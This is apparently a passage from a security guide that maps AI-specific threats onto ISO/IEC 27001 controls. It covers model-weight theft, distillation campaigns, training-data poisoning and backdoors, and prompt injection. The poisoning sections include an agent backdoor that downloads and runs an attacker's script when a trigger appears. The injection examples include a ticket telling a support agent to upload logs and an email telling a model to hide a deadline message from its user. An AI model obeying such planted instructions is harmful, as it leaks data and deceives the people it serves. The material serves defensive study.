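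The researchers then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it addresses. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible for states but not for the first three classes of attacker, so a company needs defences against them only from SL4 upwards.

| Level | Attackers the protection should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Not specified |
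| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The levels summarise expert opinion, and nobody has measured how many thefts each one prevents. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a company's claim to meet SL3 isn't equivalent to an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

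The scale still helps a buyer because it links each measure to a type of attacker. A company can say it plans to defend against criminal gangs but not states, and an outsider can compare its measures with that goal.

### One control at three strengths

The table lists some of RAND's measures next to the Annex A controls they would come under. An auditor could accept the measures in any of the three columns as meeting the control, if the company's risk assessment supported them.

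| Annex A control | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 Inventory of assets | Main copies in cloud storage, others allowed | Copies only on servers, with checks for any that break the rules | A few centrally managed copies, and employees can't make more |
| 8.3 Access restriction | Relevant groups of employees | Relevant employees, which can mean the whole development team | Nobody reads the weights directly, and people use approved software instead |
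| 8.5 Authentication | Password plus a text message or app | Hardware key, used again after a short interval | As SL2, with more than one person approving sensitive actions |
| 8.24 Cryptography | At least 128-bit encryption | At least 256-bit, with keys in a management system | As SL2, with keys on dedicated devices |

Larkfield is somewhere between SL1 and SL2 on this table. Its four authorised engineers use hardware keys, and even RAND's strictest experts asked only for the number to be cut to the low tens. But any of the four can download the weights. At SL3, an engineer could send text to the model and receive an answer, or run an approved training job, but could not copy the weights.

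Approved software also has to be hard to misuse. RAND gives the example of a program that returns the single weight at a given position. An engineer could run it repeatedly until it had returned every weight.

SL3 would also require Larkfield to keep its weights on machines it doesn't share with other organisations. That would be expensive for a small firm, and most of what a thief would get is already public because Larkfield started from a published model. SL2 therefore seems a sensible target.

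Larkfield's planned cap on outgoing data would protect a large file better than a small one. If its fine-tuned model takes up 140 gigabytes and the cap lets one gigabyte a day leave its systems, a thief would need 140 days to copy the model, or 35 after compressing it to a quarter of its size. Somebody would probably notice in that time. But if Larkfield's fine-tuning produced a separate file of adjustments, that file might be only half a gigabyte. A thief could copy it within a day without exceeding the cap, then combine it with the published model.

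The cap is therefore more useful to a developer with a very large secret model. Even there, some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others said they don't work and get in the way of legitimate use. An attacker who controls the server could switch off a software cap. RAND lists limits built into hardware at SL4, where it no longer trusts software for the most critical protections.

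### Who holds a developer to a level?

In their safety policies, AI developers usually state which attackers they plan for. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommended RAND security levels for models that reach certain dangerous abilities, including roughly SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that can fully automate it. These were recommendations for future models, so they don't show what protection Google's models had at the time.

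Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard had more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on outgoing data. Anthropic designed it to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state-backed groups. That makes it close to RAND's SL3, though SL3 also covers insiders.

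A customer can learn more about weight theft from either statement than from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. But each company wrote its own policy and can revise it, and a customer can't easily check whether the company follows it.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American compliance regimes, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and finds that a regime needs four elements: a capable institution to run it, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. ISO/IEC 27001 certification has accreditation bodies, regular audits and the threat of losing the certificate, but its requirements are the weak element because companies choose their own controls.

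They then compared four approaches for AI developers, leaving aside some developers' existing legal duties. Government-enforced standards rated high for both security and likely compliance, but would burden the industry most. Government approval of developers that want federal business came in the middle. Industry-run certification rated medium-low on security and compliance, because developers could stay out and the certifiers might weaken the requirements to attract members. Self-regulation with some government help rated low on both. These are judgements about schemes that did not yet exist, so the order is more informative than the ratings.

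The medium-low rating for industry certification may be a little pessimistic if the scheme builds on ISO/IEC 27001. Many business customers already ask for that certificate, which gives developers a commercial reason to join. Japan's cloud scheme adds a fixed set of requirements to a base certificate, and a similar extension could add RAND's SL3 measures to ISO/IEC 27001. It would need auditors who could tell whether an interface prevents copying, and a certification body might struggle to find many.

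### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They plan for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. After a June update, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) had 43 controls in 10 families.

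The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It adds guidance to the American catalogue NIST SP 800-53, which, like Annex A, often leaves the difficult choices to the organisation. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, and the organisation decides which. The draft tells developers to focus on operations involving protected models and their encryption keys, but leaves the exact list of actions to them. One of the two approvers must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of employees.

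The draft centers on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the machines that handle weights directly form smaller "weight enclaves", each within a single facility. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can't log in and experiment there. They, or AI models working for them, run experiments elsewhere on the closed network. The boundary of each enclave physically limits how much data can leave, in case every other protection fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks.

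The limit could be very inconvenient for companies that spread one training run across several data centres, because the centres must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under the limit. They also doubt whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

The design is meant for developing models and using them inside the company. Customers on the internet couldn't reach a model on the closed network, so a developer would have to keep the weights of any model it sells through an API somewhere less isolated. The draft would therefore mainly protect unreleased models, which public descriptions of ISO/IEC 27001 scopes also tend not to mention.

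Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their contributions don't commit either company to reaching SL5. A developer that wanted to reach SL5 could list the controls in its Statement of Applicability with 2029 as the due date, and an auditor could check its progress at each visit.

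### Protecting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But they have to be decrypted to run the model, and an administrator or intruder who controls the server may then be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read.

When the machine starts, the hardware records which firmware and software it has loaded and signs the record with a key built into the chip. The owner of the weights then checks the signature and the record, a step called remote attestation. If both are as expected, the owner's system sends the decryption key, and the weights become readable only inside the protected area. Larkfield could use this to keep its weights from the cloud company's employees while renting that company's GPUs.

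The method assumes that the chip's maker designed it properly and that the approved software is safe. Attestation proves which program is running, but this offers little protection if that program can export the weights. Attestation also wouldn't stop Larkfield's own engineers from approving a program that leaks them.

This protection seems to slow processing only modestly. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested NVIDIA's H100 chips and measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the GPU, so work that moves more data could slow down further.

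Physical attacks are a bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of their protection, and that commercial designs aren't meant to resist someone who can tamper with the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read secrets passing between memory and processors from Intel and AMD. They could then fake the attestation, including for NVIDIA GPUs attached to those processors.

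An attacker needs physical access to the server to do this, so guards and locked racks help. But the people with that access work for the cloud company or the data centre, and they are the people Larkfield wanted protection from. Confidential computing still makes theft much harder for an administrator working remotely. RAND lists it at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly saw it as an important next step, although in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. A company can meet control 8.24 without it, since the control requires rules for using cryptography but not encryption of data in use.

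### The ideas behind the weights

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who learned two years' worth of such methods could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

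Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are small and spread through the company. A cap of one gigabyte a day does not stop someone from taking a technique that fits on a page or in their memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways that ideas can leak, including conference talks and casual conversations. Their experts thought even the least capable attackers could exploit people in this way.

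As its main defence, the report proposes dividing the work so that few people know everything. Levels 1 and 2 consist of ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats, and levels 4 and 5 may restrict researchers' travel and communication. Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so these restrictions could harm a developer more than locking up the weights would. According to the report, a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

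Several Annex A controls apply here, such as those on classification (5.12), confidentiality agreements (6.6) and clear desks and screens (7.7). But if a company's certificate covers only its API, these controls may not extend to the researchers who know the most valuable techniques.

### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, the attacker sends the model a large number of requests and trains its own model on the answers, which is why developers usually call it distillation. The copy is imperfect, and the attacker needs its own computers and engineers to train it. But hardware keys and locked storage don't prevent extraction, because the attacker uses the model's normal interface and doesn't need access to the weights.

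In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of large-scale distillation attacks in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In a June letter to two US senators, it made a similar accusation against people linked to Alibaba, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). In September it named seven companies, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the size of one Alibaba operation.

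| Disclosed in 2026 | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| June | People linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba, one operation | 151 million | Not given |

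The June and September figures for Alibaba may overlap, so adding up the column could count some exchanges twice.

OpenAI made a similar complaint in February 2026, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

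Some details in the agencies' advisory look unreliable. It dates one DeepSeek campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek used. The American developers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Still, two developers and three agencies describe much the same methods, so large-scale distillation very probably took place.

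Control 8.16, on monitoring for anomalous behaviour, is the most relevant control in Annex A, but monitoring each account separately would miss most of this activity. The June case involved 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days across 25,000 accounts, or about 26 a day per account, which is fewer than a busy programmer might send in a morning. RAND's SL3 limit on requests per user would have made little difference for the same reason.

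Anthropic found the February campaigns by comparing accounts for similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also exchanged information with other companies. A developer could do all this under the controls on monitoring (8.16) and threat intelligence (5.7). But a developer whose risk assessment doesn't cover extraction could also pass an audit while monitoring only for stolen passwords and unusual downloads.

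Control 8.36 in ISO/IEC 27017:2026, on unauthorised use of cloud services, is mostly about a company's own employees, but it could protect a customer indirectly. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, and ClawBeat reports that distillers bought users' transcripts from some of them. If a Larkfield engineer used a cheap reseller, claim letters could end up in another company's training data.

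Terms of use are the developer's other main tool. Anthropic forbids this kind of copying in its terms and doesn't offer commercial access in China, so it can close accounts that break these rules, but new accounts soon replace them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

It is debatable whether distillation counts as a security failure under ISO/IEC 27001, because the developer meant to send the answers to whoever held the account, and nobody altered the model or made it unavailable. The case is clearer when the attacker obtains something the developer meant to keep secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes how the operators tricked models into revealing their protected reasoning, the internal record a model produces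 while working through a task, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Since OpenAI withholds that record, its disclosure looks like an ordinary loss of confidentiality.

Newer defences may work better than closing accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. But a 90 per cent cut to an operation the size of Alibaba's, which made 151 million exchanges, would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all three February campaigns combined.

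The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which could harm innocent customers. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as huge volumes of repetitive requests on a narrow subject. An insurance service that sends thousands of claim letters a day with the same instructions fits that description well. If a provider mistook Larkfield for a distiller and quietly worsened the answers it received, insurers could refuse valid claims without anyone knowing why. Larkfield should ask any endpoint provider whether it alters answers, and try to get a contractual promise that the provider will contact Larkfield before doing so.

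## Why do the controls miss poisoned data and manipulated inputs?

Integrity controls show that nobody has changed data without permission, but not that the data was harmless when somebody approved it or that a model trained on it will behave well. Suppose a company collects 100 million web pages into a training file, and an attacker wrote a few hundred of them. The company calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it before every training run. The checksum matches each time because the attacker's pages were in the file from the start.

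A strange sentence in a customer's record usually has no effect on ordinary software. But a language model learns its behaviour from its training data and may follow instructions in the text it reads, so an attacker can change what the model does using data the company meant to accept.

Integrity controls stop some poisoning. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, at about $60. A checksum of the content recorded when the list was compiled would expose the change, but it would not detect content that was already poisoned by then.

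### Data poisoning and the 250-document experiment

Attackers often poison training data to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that this required poisoning a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. The attack looked impractical because, for a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the attacker would have to supply 260 million of them.

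In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, which gave the largest models more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, and ran every combination three times.

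The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a newly trained model, whereas many other backdoors appear reliably only after further training.

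They tested each model on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size by the end of training. Using 100 documents did not work reliably at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest models' standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest models'.

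The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is more relevant to a small firm such as Larkfield. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The main experiment had important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour that gains an attacker little, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. The models trained from scratch did not go through post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the main experiment doesn't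 prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way to steal data.

### Later work on poisoning

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour in models with up to 4 billion weights, trained as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. Any file path containing the word "anthropic" triggered it, and an employee of that company might type one without prompting from the attacker.

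With 0.1 per cent of the training text poisoned, the backdoor survived clean post-training, and larger models were more vulnerable. The researchers gave each model 32 tries at each prompt containing the trigger. The largest model issued the command at least once on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The largest model issued it in about half of all individual tries.

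But 0.1 per cent was roughly half a million documents. In five runs with 250 documents, none of the finished agents issued the command. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest model issued it at least once on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Each of these low-dose results comes from a single run, so they don't rule out a better-designed attack. Still, the figure of 250 seems to apply to gibberish and other simple behaviours, not to a backdoor that takes over a computer.

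The most effective poisoned documents were also the hardest to spot. They stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, as though describing routine maintenance, and produced the 92.7 per cent. Imitation conversations that showed the agent obeying the trigger reached only 3.2 per cent.

An attacker also has to get documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled from a large web archive. In simulations, 72 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the developers' usual quality filters. Overall, a random page had about a 0.13 per cent chance of carrying a planted comment into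 the training set.

At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 attempts, most of which would fail because the page had no comment section. If every site accepted the comments and the archive visited every page, an attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300 comments, which commenting software could post.

Some processing removes poison by accident. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the training text, the gibberish attack disappeared, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. They also trained models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, the larger models kept less of the bias than the smaller ones, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite for commands. So how well poison survives seems to depend heavily on the attacker's goal.

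An auditor checking a training pipeline would probably start with access restriction (8.3), supplier agreements (5.20), change management (8.32) and security testing before release (8.29). The company could show who may add data, who approved each batch and how the finished model scored. All these records could be in order even if the model had been trained on a poisoned comment. The test scores would be especially misleading. After initial training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, while the clean one scored 58.3 per cent.

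### Tampered third-party models

Many companies download a model instead of training one, and they inherit whatever somebody trained into it. An attacker may have altered a copy and uploaded it under a familiar name, or the original publisher may have trained the model on poisoned data, perhaps without knowing it.

A company can catch an altered copy of a file by comparing its checksum or digital signature with the publisher's. This is a good integrity control, and an auditor can easily confirm that engineers use it. But a backdoor in the original file passes this check, because it was already there when the publisher signed the file.

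The most relevant controls are those on suppliers, especially 5.21 on the technology supply chain, and 8.7 on malware. A malware scanner can look for executable code in a model file, but it would not flag a learned backdoor, which consists of slightly different values among billions of weights. An auditor would look for a list of approved publishers, a record of each model's version and the scan results, none of which would reveal the backdoor.

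Outside tools bring a similar risk. Agents often connect to email, databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) explains that a developer could list a connector in the MCP registry by proving control of a code repository or web domain, with no review of the code. One unofficial connector for Postmark, an email service, secretly copied attackers on every email it sent. An organization that accepted a registry listing as proof of vetting in its supplier procedure would have approved the connector.

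### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. The model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and may not keep them apart. Errico and colleagues give the example of a customer's support ticket claiming that, to solve the problem, the support agent must collect all the logs it can reach and upload them to a certain address. An agent with the necessary access might do it.

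Annex A's controls on application security requirements (8.26) and secure coding (8.28) come closest to covering manipulated inputs. An auditor applying them would expect a company to check input before its software uses it. These checks work well against older attacks, in which hostile text contains characters or commands a form should never accept. The support ticket contains only ordinary English, so it would pass them. A filter can look for suspicious phrases, but the attacker can reword the ticket to avoid them.

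*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, programming and operating a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the model to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

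The attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3 per cent of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and some attack templates worked on models from several developers.

These rates are probably higher than a company would see from a typical attacker, because the competitors could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they needed. A stranger sending an email would have to guess. But the competitors had only one turn to manipulate the model, and a real attacker could try again the next day.

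Newer models resist prompt injection better. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, had run it again several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Decoder reports that on a Gray Swan test that gives attackers 15 attempts, their success rate fell from 5.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, and that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says it performed similarly or better on every prompt injection test reported, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. These are Anthropic's tests of its own models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

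### Inferring training data from answers

A model can reveal information about its training data to someone with only ordinary access to it. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a letter, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to similar text they weren't. If the service reports the probability of each word, the attacker can compare the letter's probability under this model with its probability under another. If a company fine-tuned its model only on letters from cancer patients, correctly inferring that a letter was in the training data reveals the writer's diagnosis.

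Model inversion uses a model's answers to reconstruct information the attacker doesn't have. An attacker might enter the opening of a claim letter hundreds of times and look for a name or address that keeps appearing. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a summary of new guidance on AI security, treats the two attacks together. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) also groups them, listing both under privacy. Model extraction, by contrast, is meant to copy the model's abilities.

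The nearest controls are privacy protection (5.34), data masking (8.11) and data leakage prevention (8.12). An auditor would ask whether the company removed names before training and whether anything checks the model's answers for personal data. Masking helps a lot against inversion, since the model can't repeat a name that wasn't in its training data. It helps less against membership inference, because an attacker with the original letter can mask it the same way and test the result. An output filter doesn't help much either, because the attacker only needs to learn whether the letter was in the training data, and the answers that reveal this may contain no personal data.

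| Attack | Nearest Annex A controls | What an auditor would look at | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 5.20, 8.3, 8.29, 8.32 | Access lists, supplier terms, batch approvals, test results | Harmful data from a permitted source, and backdoors that ordinary tests don't trigger |
| Tampered third-party model | 5.19, 5.21, 8.7 | Approved publishers, checksums, malware scans | A backdoor in the publisher's own weights |
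| Prompt injection | 8.3, 8.16, 8.26, 8.28 | Input checks, the agent's permissions, monitoring | Well-formed text that the model takes as an instruction |
| Inference of training data | 5.34, 8.11, 8.12 | Masking, output filters, limits on use | What permitted answers reveal about individual records |

### Can a company add the missing controls?

ISO/IEC 27001 can arguably address all four threats, since a company must identify its own risks (6.1.2) and may add any control (6.1.3), as Larkfield did for its training letters. Errico and colleagues complain that the standard has no specific controls for agents' connections to tools, but it also lacks them for many other technologies. Two of the three work for companies that sell compliance or security products, so they have some interest in finding gaps.

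The reply is correct about the text, but an added control is useful only if a good measure exists and an auditor can tell whether it works. How well these conditions are met varies a great deal among the four attacks.

An auditor's usual method of sampling is nearly useless for finding poisoned web data. If the 260 billion tokens used to train a 13-billion-weight model came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing any. Sampling works better for fine-tuning data. If 250 of 60,000 letters were poisoned, an auditor who read 500 at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one, but would still have to recognise it.

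A filter has a similar problem. If 250 documents are enough for an attack and a filter removes 90 per cent of the poison, the attacker can post 2,500. An auditor could still ask the company to plant harmless test documents in its own pipeline and count how many the filter catches. The result would be much better evidence than a signed approval form, but it would only cover the kinds of poison the company thought to plant.

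A company can't prove that a downloaded model has no trigger, because nobody can try every possible input. It can reduce the risk by choosing publishers that disclose their training data and by limiting what the model may do, but an auditor who wrote that the company had "verified" the model would be overstating the evidence.

It is easier to measure how well an attacker can infer what was in the training data. The company can set aside some records before training, then ask a tester to tell them apart from records the model did train on. If the two groups are the same size, guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time, so a score of 52 per cent suggests little leakage and 80 per cent suggests a serious problem. Even when the average score is low, a few unusual records may be easy to identify. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training, puts a mathematical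 limit on how much any one record can affect the model, but usually makes the model less accurate.

An auditor can ask how often prompt injection attacks succeed, but a single rate means little. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Useful evidence would include the model version, the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

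Companies have better tools for limiting the damage. An agent can leak data if it can read private information, read text that outsiders can influence and send messages out. Errico and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's tools so that it doesn't have all three abilities at once. Hu and colleagues recommend similar measures against backdoors, such as running agents in isolation, allowing only listed commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures fit well under existing Annex A controls on access and networks, and an auditor can test them without knowing much about machine learning. If a company allows its support agent to send data only to two approved addresses, the auditor can ask an engineer to try to make the agent send a harmless file to a third.

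Such limits make agents less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax them. The limits also don't protect the content of an answer. For example, an agent that can't send email can still tell an employee that a forged invoice is genuine.

A company also has to decide how likely these attacks are, and the available incident counts are a poor guide. Huwyler classified 133 AI incidents reported between May and November 2025. Of these, 81 were misuse, a category that includes prompt injection, deepfakes and disinformation. Another 36 were unreliable outputs and seven came through the supply chain, which leaves at most nine for poisoning. That figure is weak support for a likelihood of 1 in a risk register, because somebody has to notice an incident before it can enter a database, and a backdoor stays hidden until the attacker uses the trigger.

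## Which newer standards and rules cover the AI-specific threats?

ISO/IEC 27090:2026, published in October 2026, covers poisoning, prompt injection and several related attacks against AI systems. Like ISO/IEC 27017 and 27018, it is guidance, so a company can't be certified against it alone. Other documents cover many of the same threats. Auditors can certify a company against some of those documents, and the EU's AI Act legally requires certain systems to be protected against these attacks.

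### ISO/IEC 27090

The standard is for organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI systems, according to ISO/IEC (2026). That includes Larkfield, which fine-tunes a model, and the insurers that only send letters to it.

It covers at least a dozen attacks, with about a page of advice on each, according to ISO27001security. Each entry describes the attack and its possible consequences, and explains how to detect and mitigate it. The attacks include data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing, prompt injection and output injection.

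In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong. For example, a claimant could add noise that people can't see to a photograph of a dented car so that a model classifies the car as a write-off. Output injection usually means that a model's answer carries something harmful into the software that receives it, such as a command that a database then runs.

CEN/CLC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard, takes its definition of model stealing from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. The definition includes both copying a model directly and rebuilding it from its outputs. Larkfield should still list these as separate risks, because they need different defences.

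Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 maps the attacks to the stages of an AI system's life and the assets they affect. It may be the most useful part for a certified company, because ISO/IEC 27001 has no catalogue of threats. Larkfield's staff could check their risk register against the annex, asset by asset, and would probably notice if it omitted poisoned training letters. An auditor can't raise a nonconformity just because a company ignored ISO/IEC 27090, but could ask why its risk assessment leaves out an attack that a published standard describes.

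Two shorter annexes cover AI-specific versions of conventional attacks and federated machine learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data.

The standard also discusses how mitigations interact. At Larkfield, they can conflict. It stopped recording most claim letters to protect people's privacy, but the letters would help its engineers investigate suspected prompt injections.

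A page per attack is enough to introduce the subject, but a company would need more detail to build a defence. OWASP, a non-profit community that works on software security, offers 383 pages of free guidance in its *AI Exchange*, including a section on testing. OWASP says this material shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft European standard. A small firm could start with the *AI Exchange* before paying for the ISO text.

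### Accidents, insiders and other people

Hinson complained in ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, written when the standard was a final draft, that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and gives too little attention to accidents such as design flaws and power failures, to insiders, and to harm beyond the organisation that owns the system. He repeated most of these criticisms after the standard was published.

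ISO/IEC 27090's neglect of accidents matters least if the company already has an ISMS. ISO/IEC 27001 covers any risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so Larkfield would have to deal with an outdated configuration file whether or not ISO/IEC 27090 covers this.

Employees and contractors are a bigger problem than outsiders because they have easier access to training data. The advice on detecting poisoned data may still help, since a planted letter looks much the same whoever wrote it. But Larkfield would have to look elsewhere for measures such as vetting the people who label its letters or splitting the work between them.

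Harm to other people is the most serious omission, because ISO/IEC 27001 also allows Larkfield to leave out harm to a claimant whose valid claim the model rejects.

Hinson acknowledges that such a fast-moving field is extremely difficult to standardise. An ISO standard takes three years or more to develop, and work on this one began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. He expects later editions to improve.

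### ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27091, will give guidance on privacy risks in AI systems. ISO/IEC registered the final draft for formal approval on 13 July 2026 but had not published the standard by mid-October.

The previous draft of ISO/IEC 27091 discussed membership inference, model inversion and the extraction of training data. It also discussed insider risk, which Hinson's account of ISO/IEC 27090 does not. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, the draft's advice on these threats was generic, such as limiting access, replacing names with codes, and filtering inputs and outputs.

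Hinson thinks the draft does not deal adequately with people who withdraw consent after a model has trained on their data. If he is right, the draft would not tell Larkfield how to answer a request from Anna Reid to remove her letter from the model. ISO/IEC 27701, the certifiable privacy standard, would still apply to how Larkfield handled her request.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets requirements for an AI management system, and companies can be certified to it. It has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so a company with an ISMS can reuse much of its procedure for audits, management reviews and corrections. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it requires a Statement of Applicability (SoA). Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* lists 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard's Annex A.

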